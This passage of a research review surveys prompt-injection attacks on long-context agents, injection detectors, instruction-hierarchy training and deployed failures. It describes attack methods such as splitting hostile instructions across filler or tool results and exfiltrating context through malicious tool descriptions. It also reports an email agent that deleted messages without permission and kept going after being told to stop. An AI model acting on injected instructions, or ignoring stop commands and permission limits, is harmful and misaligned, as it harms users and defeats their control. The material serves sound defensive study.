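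Liu and colleagues think that the trusted instruction at the start is less able to override instructions that come later. If so, hostile instructions should work better at the end of a document than in the middle, but the results do not show this. The surrounding text also differs by position, and a command may look odder in the first line of a program than further down. Whatever the explanation, a developer gains little by checking only the beginning of each document.

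### Detectors on long text

Detectors check a text for injections before the agent acts on it. The table shows how nine detectors performed on the synthetic documents in *LongPIBench*, with ranges across the four tasks.

| Detector | Harmless documents flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Known-answer detection and a DistilBERT classifier | 100% | 0% |
| DataSentinel | 54–100% | 0–14% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 41–95% | 0–5% |
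| Attention Tracker | 23–43% | 0–21% |
| Prompt Guard | 0–4% | 37–98% |
| PIShield | 0% | 13–85% |
| A DeBERTa classifier and an embedding classifier | 0% | 100% |

Four of the nine methods gave the same verdict on every document and so detected nothing. One of them, known-answer detection, gives a model the document and a test instruction, then flags the document if the model fails to carry out the instruction, on the theory that something in the document must have distracted it. A long harmless document might also distract the model, which would explain why the method flagged everything.

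When Liu and colleagues split documents into segments, larger segments led to more missed attacks and smaller ones to more false alarms, and no detector reached a good balance at any size. Chunking involved the same trade-off in *LongGuard*, where one suspicious piece was enough to flag the whole text. False alarms increase partly because each additional segment is another chance for a mistake. If a detector wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless segments, and its errors are independent, it will flag 18 percent of harmless documents with 20 segments and 63 percent of those with 100.

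A detector can also become miscalibrated on long text while still being able to distinguish attacks from harmless text. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) describes a test that used slices of 20 to 2,000 words from one email collection. At each length, the detector read 500 harmless slices and 500 with an injection in the middle. Its AUROC fell only from 1.0000, a perfect score, to 0.9978. But its scores for harmless text rose with length, and with the threshold fixed at 0.5, it flagged every harmless slice of 2,000 words.

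The remedy in that case is to set a different threshold for each length, which adds no expense and does not require shorter documents. The scores also moved in the opposite direction from those of most guardrails in *LongGuard*, which labelled texts safe more often as length increased. Greater length does not always make detectors more lenient. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports that some detectors caught long, explicit attacks but missed short ones that contained fewer cues.

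Formatting and source labels also affect how often detectors flag harmless text. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports that a detector called PIGuard wrongly flagged 24.6 percent of passages from software README files, but only 5.6 percent after HTML tables, badges and links were removed. Another detector, Sheltron, accepts a label for the source of a text. Its false alarm rate on harmless AgentDojo outputs fell from 28.6 to 10.6 percent when they were labeled as tool results instead of "other". Even so, PIGuard caught fewer than 15 percent of the attacks when its threshold was set to flag only 1 percent of harmless AgentDojo outputs.

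Some detectors also respond more to alarming words than to the presence of an instruction. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three released detectors on documents with planted instructions. Some of these instructions spread scams and misinformation, while others changed what the model did, for example by making it answer in another language. All three detectors missed most of the instructions that changed the model's behavior. Across all the attacks they missed, their average estimated probability that the text was safe was at least 99 percent. Sending uncertain cases to a human reviewer would therefore not have caught these attacks. Biswas cut every input at 512 tokens, so the failures do not depend on long documents.

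Geng and colleagues designed PISanitizer to remove injected instructions from long text. It first prompts a helper model, such as Llama-3.1-8B, to follow any instructions in the document. It has the helper generate a single token, measures how much attention each part of the document received, and deletes runs of neighbouring tokens with high attention. The agent's model then reads the cleaned text. The more strongly an injection makes a model follow it, the more attention it should draw and the more likely PISanitizer is to remove it.

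The researchers report that attacks almost never succeeded, processing several thousand tokens took about 1.8 seconds, and performance on ordinary tasks dropped little. But the method assumes that a document contains only data, so it could also delete a request in an email that the user wants the agent to carry out.

### Filler in an agent's tool results

*LongPIBench* tests models that read one document in a single pass, not agents that call tools over many steps. Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026) come closer to that case in *Divide and Inject*. They hid attacks in the emails, code repositories and Slack messages that an agent retrieved through its tools, with or without about 8,000 tokens of filler. The attacks aimed to steal data, delete it or damage someone's reputation. An automated search rewrote each attack after every failure and ran the agent up to 129 times per search.

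In one form of attack, the researchers stated the hostile instruction in full. In the other, they split it into two fragments and added a cue elsewhere in the text for the agent to combine them. The table gives the attack success rates for each model over 81 pairs of a user task and an attack goal.

| Model | Complete, no filler | Complete, with filler | Split, no filler | Split, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
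| GPT-5.1 | 46.9% | 29.6% | 0% | 65.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 37.0% | 35.8% | 0% | 91.4% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 23.5% | 17.3% | 0% | 72.8% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 9.9% | 18.5% | 0% | 71.6% |
| Average | 29.3% | 25.3% | 0% | 75.3% |

For complete instructions, the length added by filler made little difference on average, which agrees with what Liu and colleagues found for an undefended model reading documents. Filler made GPT-5.1 somewhat more resistant and may have made Qwen-3.6-27B less resistant.

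Filler had a very large effect on split instructions, which never succeeded without it. This is surprising because in the jailbreak experiments of Fu and colleagues, splitting a request accounted for most of the attack's success even without padding. One possible reason for the difference is that two fragments and a cue are conspicuous in a tool result that contains nothing else. In the jailbreak experiments, the user supplied the pieces and asked about them, so the model had good reason to combine them.

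Split instructions can succeed without a very long context. Across all seven models in the study, they succeeded 54 percent of the time with 2,000 tokens of filler and 61 percent with either 8,000 or 16,000. The four models in the table have a higher average because Lee and colleagues chose the models with the largest gains for the comparison with no filler. The automated search also contributed a great deal, since fixed fragments succeeded only 5 percent of the time without it.

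GPT-5.6 Luna was the most resistant model. Complete instructions succeeded against it in 1.2 percent of cases. Split instructions succeeded in 8.6 percent of cases with up to 8,000 tokens of filler and in 14.8 percent with 16,000. The increase at 16,000 tokens is five more successes out of 81, which is weak evidence that length matters for this model. Splitting the instruction did help the attacker, but attacks still succeeded far less often than against the other models.

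An attacker who controls several sources can also place the fragments in separate tool results. This attack succeeded 41 percent of the time with 8,000 tokens of filler and 48 percent with 16,000, though it also repeated each fragment and added a passage that prepared the agent to combine them. A defence that checks each tool result separately would examine only half of the instruction at a time. Keeping the results in separate contexts would stop the agent from combining the fragments, but would also interfere with tasks that require combining information from several sources.

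*ContextLeak* (2026) also found no effect of prompt length. In this attack, a malicious tool's description persuades the agent to call the tool and pass it the contents of the agent's context. The researchers grouped real user prompts by length, and the attack worked consistently well on every group. They suggest that its success depends on the meaning of the tool's description, which doesn't change with the length of the prompt. More capable and more recent models tended to be more vulnerable.

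### Injections the agent never reaches

Attacks can appear to get weaker later in a run for a reason unrelated to context length. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) placed the same hostile instruction in the result of one of an agent's first five tool calls. The 20 tasks involved calendars, email, files, permissions and data deletion, and each was planned to take three tool calls. GPT-4o-mini ran every task once for each position.

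| Tool call with the injection | Attack succeeded | Agent reached it but did not comply | Agent never reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 of 20 | 6 | 2 |
| Second | 4 of 20 | 3 | 13 |
| Third | 2 of 20 | 5 | 13 |
| Fourth | 0 of 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Fifth | 0 of 20 | 1 | 19 |

The attack's success rate fell from 60 percent when the instruction was placed at the first tool call to zero when it was placed at the fourth, mainly because the agent had already finished its task before reaching the instruction. When a user asked about the week's meetings, for example, the agent checked the calendar and answered without calling the contact tool that held the instruction. No planned sequence included a fourth or fifth call, so the agent reached those only when it made extra calls.

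The experiment did not measure the effect of length, because it neither added text to the context nor compared long and short tool results. The runs to compare are those in which the agent reached the instruction. It complied in 12 of 18 such runs at the first call, 4 of 7 at the second and 2 of 7 at the third. Seven runs at each of the later positions are too few to establish that the decline is a trend. In one of the two runs in which the agent complied at the third position, it had called the tool out of order, as its first step.

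Rashidi points out that cleaning only the first tool result would have prevented two thirds of the successful attacks. That would be poor advice for agents with longer tasks. An agent that must open sixty emails will reach the fortieth, so its late position is no disadvantage to an attacker who wrote it. Allowing the agent more steps made no difference in these experiments, because it stopped when it had an answer.

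Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out no attacks at any position, partly because it often used no tools. When the instruction was in the first tool result, the model answered 9 of the 20 tasks without calling a tool. In the other 11, it called at least one tool and never followed the instruction. That is a good result, but 0 out of 11 is statistically compatible with a true rate of compliance as high as about 26 percent.

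Success again varied with wording when position stayed the same. At the first call, a neutral version of the instruction succeeded in 5 of 20 trials, one that claimed authority in 12, and one that gave the agent a new role in 15. Rashidi tested each style only against the authority version and found no significant difference. Applying the same test to the neutral and role versions gives a p-value of about 0.004, so that gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

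### Instructions that fit the task

Injections are harder to block when they resemble information the agent needs. Weng and colleagues built AgentLure, a benchmark of 320 such attacks in which the user's request leaves out details the agent has to find in its context. In one example, involving an electricity bill, the attacker adds a second payment that uses the same payment tool as the real one, so a defence that permits only the tools the task requires would not block it.

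With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, 28.8 percent of these attacks succeeded without a defence. On AgentDojo, which uses more generic injections, 38.1 percent succeeded against the same agent, so fitting an instruction to the task did not make it more persuasive overall. Fitted instructions showed their advantage when the researchers added defences. Attack success was 34.7 percent with markers around outside text and 33.1 percent when the agent was told to treat such text as data. Restricting the agent's tools reduced attack success to 8.8 percent, but also cut the share of ordinary tasks it completed from 92.5 to 65 percent.

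ARGUS, the researchers' own defence, leaves the text in the context and checks what each action is based on. It works in four steps:

1. When the agent reads something new, ARGUS divides it into passages and marks each as benign or anomalous, depending on whether earlier trusted material supports it.
2. When the agent proposes an action that would change something, ARGUS traces each detail of the action, such as the amount and the recipient, to the passages it came from.
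3. If any detail rests on an anomalous passage, ARGUS checks whether the benign passages alone would justify the action.
4. It also checks that the action stays within the user's original request, and otherwise blocks it and tells the agent what to verify.

ARGUS reduced attack success to 3.8 percent while using 24 percent more tokens than the undefended agent. Without the first step, which separates trustworthy from untrustworthy passages, the rate rose to 25 percent, which suggests that this step accounts for most of the reduction. When attackers knew the full design and rewrote their injections to evade it, 5.9 percent succeeded. The defense was weakest for messages passed between agents, where success rose from 2.5 to 15 percent. The experiments did not vary the length of the context, so they do not show whether ARGUS would sort passages as accurately in a run of several hundred thousand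 tokens.

An attacker can also use details from the user's conversation. *ContextLure* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can read an earlier harmless exchange but not change it. The attacker picks out a detail, such as a failed transfer, and later plants an instruction that presents the malicious action as the way to fix it. On AgentDojo, this succeeded 33.8 percent of the time against Qwen3.5-27B, compared with 20.3 percent for the benchmark's standard attack. The abstract gives the success rate as 67.4 percent, but the results table lists that number as the share of user tasks completed.

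Most of the improvement may come from better writing in general, because an existing attack that fakes parts of a conversation reached 32.3 percent. The earlier exchange was only five messages long. A longer history could plausibly help an attacker by providing more details to cite, but Han and colleagues did not vary the length.

Successful injections can be very short. In *AUTOPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) had a model write injections using 132 sub-techniques from 34 broader techniques, and revise those that failed. Against Qwen3.6-35B on AgentDojo, the successful injections had a median length of 31 words, or roughly 40 to 50 tokens. The medians for three other automated attackers were 70, 112 and 219 words. AutoPI's injections are short partly because the writing model was told to produce one short line. The attacker with the longest injections also succeeded in the most scenarios,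 84 percent compared with 43 percent for AutoPI's full search, though it had the advantage of prior training.

Even so, a limit on the size of tool results could block a 31-word instruction only by blocking almost everything else. The choice of model made a much larger difference. With up to 529 attempts per scenario, AutoPI's full search succeeded in 6 of 97 scenarios against Claude Haiku 5.5, a small current model. The benchmark's standard attack had already succeeded in 4 of those on the first attempt.

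## Experiments on whether system instructions keep their priority in long conversations

Late in a long conversation, a model may break a rule in its system prompt for either of two reasons. It may forget the rule, meaning that it stops applying the rule even though nothing in the context contradicts it, or it may follow a later message that contradicts the rule. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) similarly distinguishes following an instruction from deciding which of two conflicting instructions prevails. Researchers can test for forgetting by stating a rule once and then changing the subject. To test whether a later message overrides the rule, they need to compare conversations with and without that message, because a model that finds the rule too difficult would fail in both.

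### How models learn to rank instructions

Developers teach models the instruction hierarchy with examples in which messages from different sources agree or conflict. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) used both kinds in *The Instruction Hierarchy*. For instructions that agree, they split a request into parts and placed the parts at different levels of the hierarchy. For instance, the system prompt might ask for replies in French and the user for a three-sentence summary. They trained the model to answer the whole request. For instructions that conflict, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one. Both kinds of example are necessary because a model trained only on conflicts could learn to ignore every instruction from a user or a document.

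Later work mostly uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers and learns from their scores. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) used Claude Sonnet 4 to rewrite half of a set of user prompts so that they conflicted with the system prompt. The model being trained earned a reward only if it worked out how the system and user prompts were related before carrying out the task.

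At OpenAI, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, objected that the attacks in this data are fixed and fairly weak, and that some of the tasks are hard in themselves. A model can then fail without having misjudged which instruction ranks higher. Their own training works as follows:

1. A language model writes a simple task. It consists of a high-ranking instruction, such as a rule that every reply must be valid JSON, an empty slot for a lower-ranking message, and a short program that checks replies against the instruction.
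2. During training, an attacker model without safety guardrails fills the slot. It proposes a message, sees whether the model in training breaks the rule, and revises the message until it stops or runs out of attempts.
3. The model in training answers the completed prompt several times, and the program scores each answer.
4. The scores are used to make answers that kept the rule more likely.

The attacks get harder as training continues because the attacker practises against the current version of the model. Some tasks only look forbidden, such as one in which the system prompt contains a password and a note that it is not confidential. The model fails this task if it refuses to reveal the password. When the researchers left such tasks out, the model's average score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95.0 to 83.1 percent.

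Guo and colleagues also define the hierarchy exactly. Their procedure starts with all possible replies and goes through the roles from highest rank to lowest. For each role, it keeps only the remaining replies that satisfy that role's instructions. If this would leave no replies, it ignores the instructions that caused the conflict and continues.

Training GPT-5-Mini this way raised its average score on 16 tests from 84.1 to 94.1 percent. Paid attackers who could adapt to the model's replies succeeded on 36 percent of tasks against the original model and 12 percent against the trained one, although they made more attempts per task against the trained one. The trained model did slightly worse in ordinary use, where its win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71 to 66 percent.

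One test used multi-turn conversations that OpenAI had collected from people attacking its earlier models. The trained model followed the system message over the user in 95 percent of cases, up from 84 percent. But this is an average over the whole set, and the training never deliberately lengthens conversations, so the results don't show whether the hierarchy weakens as the history grows.

Other methods try to make the model rely on the source of an instruction rather than its subject. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) describes training examples that give one text-processing task to the system prompt and a conflicting one to the user, then swap them. The correct answer changes with the swap, so the model can't succeed by always preferring the same task. *HIPO* (2026) trains the model to be as useful to the user as possible, with following the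 system prompt as a required condition. In models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, this training shifted attention towards the system prompt. Training can therefore counteract some of the dilution of attention to the system prompt in longer windows, at least in small models.

Agents also read more kinds of text than the standard roles cover. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that the application attach a priority value to each instruction, so that a developer's configuration could outrank an installed skill, which could outrank a user message.

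### Conflicts over two turns

Two studies from 2026 used IHEval, a benchmark published in 2025, to test whether system instructions keep their priority over several turns. In IHEval's rule-following task, the system prompt sets rules that a program can check. For example, the system prompt forbids commas in replies, and the user then asks for a text with at least three commas. In the multi-turn version, the user sends two messages and contradicts the system prompt either in the first message only or in both.

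Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Alignment*, found that models often recovered when only the first user message conflicted with the system prompt. When the user repeated the conflicting demand, accuracy fell below 0.15 for most of the models without special training. A more strongly worded system prompt helped models recover from a single conflict but was not enough when the conflict was repeated. The researchers describe this as a long-horizon failure, but the conversations had only two user messages. The last message also contradicts the system prompt in only one of the two conditions, so the drop in accuracy may not be due to repetition alone.

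Comparing single-turn and multi-turn conversations, with and without conflicts, is more informative. Liu, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran the same task in *IHDec*, and the table combines both studies' results for models without hierarchy training. The multi-turn conflict scores appear to be averages over conversations with one or two conflicting messages.

| Study and model | No conflict, single turn | No conflict, multi-turn | Conflict, single turn | Conflict, multi-turn |
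|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 84.3% | 83.4% | 33.5% | 26.6% |
| Yang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 71.0% | 68.8% | 13.8% | 20.3% |
| Yang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B | 76.7% | 73.7% | 11.4% | 21.8% |
| Liu, Jang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 71.0% | 75.1% | 31.3% | 23.1% |
| Liu, Jang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 66.1% | 65.9% | 15.1% | 31.2% |
| Liu, Jang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 85.6% | 27.7% | 25.8% |

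When the user's messages did not conflict with the system rules, the extra turn changed scores by about four points at most, so the models had not forgotten the rules. A conflict lowered single-turn scores by about 40 to 65 points. The models in this benchmark therefore fail because they follow the user over the rules, and most of the drop already occurs with the user's first message. With a conflict, the extra turn lowered scores for the two Qwen3 models but raised them for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, which may be because the last message in some conversations no longer contradicts the rule.

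Training for the hierarchy sometimes carried over to the second turn. Liu, Jang and colleagues tested Instructional Segment Embedding (ISE), a method that adds a learned signal to each token to show which role it came from. Llama-3.1-8B with ISE scored 26.8 percent in single-turn conflicts but 12.6 percent in multi-turn ones, worse than the model without ISE. Qwen3-8B trained with the method of Zheng and colleagues scored 47.6 percent in single-turn conflicts and 51.7 percent in multi-turn ones.

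Yang and colleagues trained their models on conflicts that a separate program had already resolved. A language model flags pairs of instructions that contradict each other, and the program selects the largest compatible set. It weights higher ranks so heavily that one system instruction outweighs any number of user instructions. The researchers used these decisions to create 43,380 pairs of replies, one that respects the hierarchy and one that breaks it, and trained the models to prefer the first. Multi-turn conflict scores rose from 26.6 to 36.6 percent in Qwen3-4B and from 20.3 to 38.7 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. But Llama's score on one harmless task, identifying a text's language under compatible instructions, fell from 95.4 to 47.9 percent. Training sequences were limited to 16,384 tokens, less than 2 percent of a million-token window.

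Explaining the hierarchy in the prompt takes fewer resources but is less reliable. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that the original IHEval study found little benefit from such explanations. In the tests by Liu, Jang and colleagues, an explicit ranking in the system prompt raised Qwen3-8B's single-turn conflict score from 27.7 to 48.9 percent, but its multi-turn score only from 25.8 to 27.5 percent. Llama's multi-turn score fell from 31.2 to 13.3 percent.

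### Models copying their own replies

When the system prompt does lose priority over turns, the model's own earlier replies may be partly responsible. If a model gives in to the user's first message, the history contains a reply that breaks the system prompt. Liu, Jang and colleagues tested the effect of such replies by replacing them and leaving the system prompt and the user's messages unchanged. They used either a neutral sentence in which the assistant said it understood and would help, or a real answer that GPT-4o had written in response to a version of the user's message without the conflicting demand. The neutral sentence improved compliance with the system prompt in every group of conversations, and the real answer improved it further.

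These results suggest that content matters more than length. The neutral sentence also shortened the context, so its benefit could have come from either the content or the length. But a real answer to a request for an essay or a summary helped more, even though it is much longer than one sentence. If length were the main cause, the shortest history should have helped most.

The most likely explanation is that models continue the pattern of their earlier replies, as they do with the invented replies in many-shot jailbreaking. The email assistant that gradually stops showing its drafts to the user would be repeating its own earlier omissions. If it had shown every draft, a conversation of the same length would have contained examples of following the rule.

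Liu, Jang and colleagues also measured how strongly each role influenced the first token of the model's reply. They calculated the probabilities of all possible first tokens, removed one role's text from the context, and calculated them again. A larger change meant a stronger influence. In Llama with ISE, the system prompt had more influence than the user in single-turn conversations where the model obeyed the system prompt, but not in multi-turn conversations, even those where the model obeyed it.

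The researchers then moved the system prompt to the end of the context in the ordinary Llama model. In the runs that failed, lower-ranking text still had more influence than the system prompt, which they take as evidence that distance from the reply is not the cause. This evidence is fairly weak, because removing the user's text also removes the task, which is bound to change the reply a lot. They describe the pattern as an association rather than a proven cause. In the many-shot experiments, moving an example refusal from the start of the context to the end made it far more effective, so position can matter in other settings.

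Their defence, also called IHDec, repeats the influence measurement as the model writes. If lower-ranking text has more influence than higher-ranking text, IHDec adjusts the probabilities of the next token. It moves them towards what the model would write without the lower-ranking text and away from what it would write without the higher-ranking text. IHDec raised Llama's multi-turn conflict score from 31.2 to 50.7 percent and roughly doubled the time per token. Qwen3-8B scored 41.9 percent with IHDec, about ten points lower than with the training by Zheng and colleagues. Using IHDec requires running altered versions of the model's computation, which most customers of closed models cannot do.

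### Two hundred turns of irrelevant text

Li and colleagues reported in 2024 that system prompts lose influence as a conversation goes on. Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, found no similar decline in a much longer test, although they had expected one. They gave GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model 12 facts and rules at the start, such as a project's codename or an instruction never to reveal a key. They then sent up to 200 user messages, each adding 400 to 800 words of irrelevant and sometimes contradictory text. At each turn, the model had to summarise the session or answer a question that depended on the original facts.

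GPT-4o still had all 12 items right when the researchers stopped its run at 142 turns, and DeepSeek had all 12 right after 200. This is good evidence that a large amount of irrelevant text does not inevitably make a model forget. It is weaker evidence about whether a model would keep following a rule it had no reason to mention.

The models often restated the facts in their summaries, so a copy was usually near the end of the context. Those copies may also have made up for text that no longer fit in the window. Two hundred messages of 400 to 800 words come to roughly 107,000 to 213,000 tokens. Ma and Liu estimated about 100,000 tokens and assumed that DeepSeek's window was large enough. If models tend to copy their earlier replies, this test gave them correct replies to copy, whereas the IHEval conflicts often gave them incorrect ones.

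The test mainly measured forgetting, but it also included attempts to override the facts. When the user tried to change the project's codename, GPT-4o pointed out the original name and asked for clarification. A model can question this kind of request much more easily than a demand about the format of its next reply, because it can ask which name is right without failing at its task.

### Coding agents and their configuration files

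Coding agents read standing instructions from configuration files at the start of a session. Common advice to developers is to keep these files short and put important rules in a particular place. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested whether following this advice makes a difference in 1,650 sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code, most of them using Claude Sonnet 4.6. The file contained an instruction to begin every function the agent wrote or changed with a particular comment. A program checked the resulting 16,050 functions. Without the file, no model added the comment, so any compliance came from the instruction.

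McMillan varied the length of the file, the position of the instruction within it, the number of configuration files, and whether a second file told the agent not to put such comments inside functions. McMillan ran 50 sessions for each combination tested, split evenly across five programming tasks. The table gives the share of functions with the required comment.

| What varied | Levels | Functions with the comment |
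|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the instruction | Top, one quarter down, middle, three quarters down, bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of files | One, two, four | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradicting instruction | Absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of the four variables had a detectable effect. A Bayesian analysis favoured no effect by about ten to one for file length and nineteen to one for the contradicting instruction. The evidence is weaker for position and the number of files, where the study could have missed differences of up to about six points. The results apply only to fairly short files. Even 500 lines fill a small part of a modern context window, so a much longer file could still have an effect.

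Most of the sessions tested whether the agent would forget the instruction, since nothing contradicted it. The others included a file that contradicted the instruction, to test whether the file would override it, and the agent was no more likely to drop the comment in these sessions. Contradictions had a very large effect in IHEval, but they came from the user's latest message and the models were much smaller. A contradiction somewhere in the context may do little harm unless it is recent or part of the current request.

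Compliance fell within sessions, with each additional function lowering the odds of compliance by 5.6 percent on average. At that rate, an agent that was adding the comment to 75 percent of functions would be adding it to about 63 percent ten functions later. McMillan noticed this pattern during the analysis rather than setting out to test it, and regards it as a finding for others to replicate. The pattern also appeared with Claude Opus 4.6 and in a second codebase.

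The results don't fit a simple effect of length. The decline was steep when the agent built an analytics dashboard, milder when it reworked a sidebar, and absent on average when it added a login system. In sessions where the agent left out the comment at least once, the median first omission came at the fourth function, before much text had accumulated. In the dashboard task, compliance in component files fell from 98 percent among the first three functions to 14 percent late in the session, but it stayed high in page and layout files.

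Copying could explain part of the decline, because each function without the comment becomes an example for the next one. But the agent still added the comment to 55 percent of functions after its first omission, so a single lapse did not make it abandon the rule. The experiment did not edit earlier functions the way Liu, Jang and colleagues edited earlier replies, so it can't separate copying from other causes.

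### Keeping instructions separate or repeating them

An application can separately store an instruction that has to apply throughout a conversation and add it to every new prompt. Hong, Zhang and colleagues built a system that does this for users' instructions rather than the developer's, described in *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026). An earlier version of the paper, *Rhea* (2025), called the system Rhea. A small classifier identifies messages that set a rule for all later replies, such as a request to begin every reply with the letter R. The system saves these messages word for word in an instruction memory and places them near the start of each new prompt.

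For the rest of the conversation, the system compares the current question with each stored reply and includes the full exchange if the two are closely related. If they are moderately related, it includes the user's message with a compressed version of the reply. It leaves out unrelated exchanges. The table shows how well Mistral-7B followed lasting instructions with different parts of the system switched on. The scale appears to run to ten, since the 2025 version describes scores above 8.1 as near-perfect.

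| Context given to the model | Adherence score |
|---|---|
| Full conversation history | 5.76 |
| Stored exchanges with compressed replies | 7.37 |
| Stored exchanges with retrieval, but no instruction memory | 1.95 |
| Full system, including instruction memory | 8.18 |

Removing the instruction memory from the full system cut the score from 8.18 to 1.95 because the retrieval step often left the instruction out of the model's input. That step looks for exchanges related to the current question, and a rule about the letter R has little to do with a question about pottery. Summaries can lose instructions in a similar way. The result is therefore stronger evidence that careless shortening can remove instructions than that long contexts cause forgetting.

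The improvement from 5.76 to 8.18 is a better measure of what the system adds to an ordinary conversation. It still reflects several changes at once, because the full system repeats the instruction, shortens the history and removes many of the model's earlier replies. In another comparison, keeping every reply gave a score of 6.63 and discarding them all gave 7.89. Earlier replies therefore seem to lower the score somewhat, although discarding them also shortens the context.

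The conversations were not especially long. In one example from the paper, the model with the full history had already broken the letter rule by the fourth turn, when its prompt contained about 479 tokens. It was still breaking the rule at the tenth turn, when the prompt had grown to about 2,369 tokens. The full system also broke the rule at the fourth turn, even though the rule was in its prompt, but followed it again at the tenth. A failure at 479 tokens probably has more to do with the model being small and older than with the size of its context window.

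An instruction memory also depends on its classifier. In a test on 418 messages, 38 of which were lasting instructions, the classifier found about 89 percent of the instructions and missed four. It also wrongly flagged about 21 ordinary messages. Saving one ordinary message as an instruction lowered adherence only slightly, to about 7.7, but a similar mistake could be more serious in an agent. If the classifier also read emails or web pages, it might save an instruction planted by a stranger, and the memory would then add it to every later prompt.

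A simpler remedy is sandwiching, which repeats the instruction after the lower-ranking text. Guo and colleagues found that this made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust but slightly reduced its general ability. After hierarchy training, the defences they added around the model brought smaller gains and reduced general ability more, and some made the model less robust. A reminder that helps one model may therefore be useless or harmful in its successor.

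For coding agents, McMillan recommends combining reminders during the session with automatic checks of the finished code, though the study tested neither. An automatic check can catch a missing comment even if the rule no longer influences the model, but it works only for rules that a program can verify.

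## Evidence from deployed agents and chatbots

Reports from deployed systems can show that a failure happens in ordinary use, but they rarely show what caused it. When an agent goes wrong after three hours, its user can't compare that run with one that had the same content but a shorter history. People also tend to report the sessions that failed, so outsiders can't tell whether long sessions fail more often than short ones. Companies have the logs needed to check this, but they usually publish their conclusions without the data.

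### Long conversations with chatbots

On February 17, 2023, Microsoft limited its new Bing chatbot to 5 turns (a question and a reply) per session and 50 per day. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* explained that very long sessions "can confuse the underlying chat model". After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic with a cleared context. *Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions* (Comeau, 2023) reports that Microsoft raised the limits to 6 and 60 within days.

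*Microsoft's Bing AI Chatbot Is Now Limited To 50 Turns Per Day* reports that Microsoft had seen that Bing could give inconsistent replies from about 15 turns. Microsoft set the limit well below that length, which it could do because most users found their answers within five turns, and only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages.

Length was not the only possible cause. Microsoft also said that users could provoke the chatbot into unhelpful replies, according to TweakTown's *Microsoft slaps limitations on Bing Chat after AI produces concerning answers*. After enough questions, the chatbot called one user an enemy. Twenty turns of provocation make the context both longer and more hostile, and a five-turn limit restricts both. Microsoft's announcement did not compare long friendly sessions with long hostile ones, so the cap shows that the company considered long sessions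 risky, but not that length itself confused the model.

OpenAI acknowledged a similar problem in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 26, 2025), writing that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first, but give an answer that violates its safeguards after many messages. OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate this weakness and could see how its product behaved in use. But the statement does not separate the effect of the number of messages from the effect of their content.

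The contents of the context window could matter a great deal. *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"* describes a lawsuit over the death of a teenager who had used ChatGPT. According to the article, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in their conversations, six times as often as the teenager did. Such a history contains many of the model's own replies about suicide, and experiments by Liu, Jang and colleagues suggest that models continue the pattern of their earlier replies. An equally long conversation about homework would not have contained those replies.

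OpenAI has since reported, in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), that safe responses in long simulated conversations improved by 50 percent for suicide and self-harm and 16 percent for harm to others. The post gives no starting rates, so a 50 percent improvement could mean a rise from 40 to 60 percent or from 60 to 90.

OpenAI trained the updated model to use more of the context by connecting a harmless-looking request with warning signs earlier in the conversation. The company also added safety summaries, short notes that carry such signs into later conversations for a limited time. In tests across several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 percent for harm to others. A strict limit on turns would have removed some of the warning signs the model needs to recognise the danger.

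### Agent failures without an attacker

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, connected the personal agent OpenClaw to her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing without her permission. The same approach had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, during which, Yue says, the agent lost her instruction. It began deleting messages in bulk. Screenshots reproduced by Willison (2026) show Yue telling it to stop three times in about two minutes while it carried on. She had to run to her computer to stop it.

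Accounts differ on how much the agent deleted. Fortune (2026) quotes the researcher Kate Crawford as saying that Yue lost her entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that the agent attempted to delete emails. One command in the screenshots targeted everything older than February 15 except a list of messages to keep, so "entire" may be an exaggeration.

Although nobody attacked this agent, the case is useful because Yue had given it similar instructions with a small inbox and a large one, which is closer to a controlled comparison than most field reports. If her diagnosis is right, the length of the context caused the failure only indirectly, by triggering compaction. A larger window might have prevented the failure, as might an application that saved the rule separately and restored it after compaction.

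Compaction does not explain why the agent kept going after the later commands to stop. The application may not have passed them to the model while the model was working, or the model may have read them and continued. The screenshots do not show which happened, and each would need a different fix.

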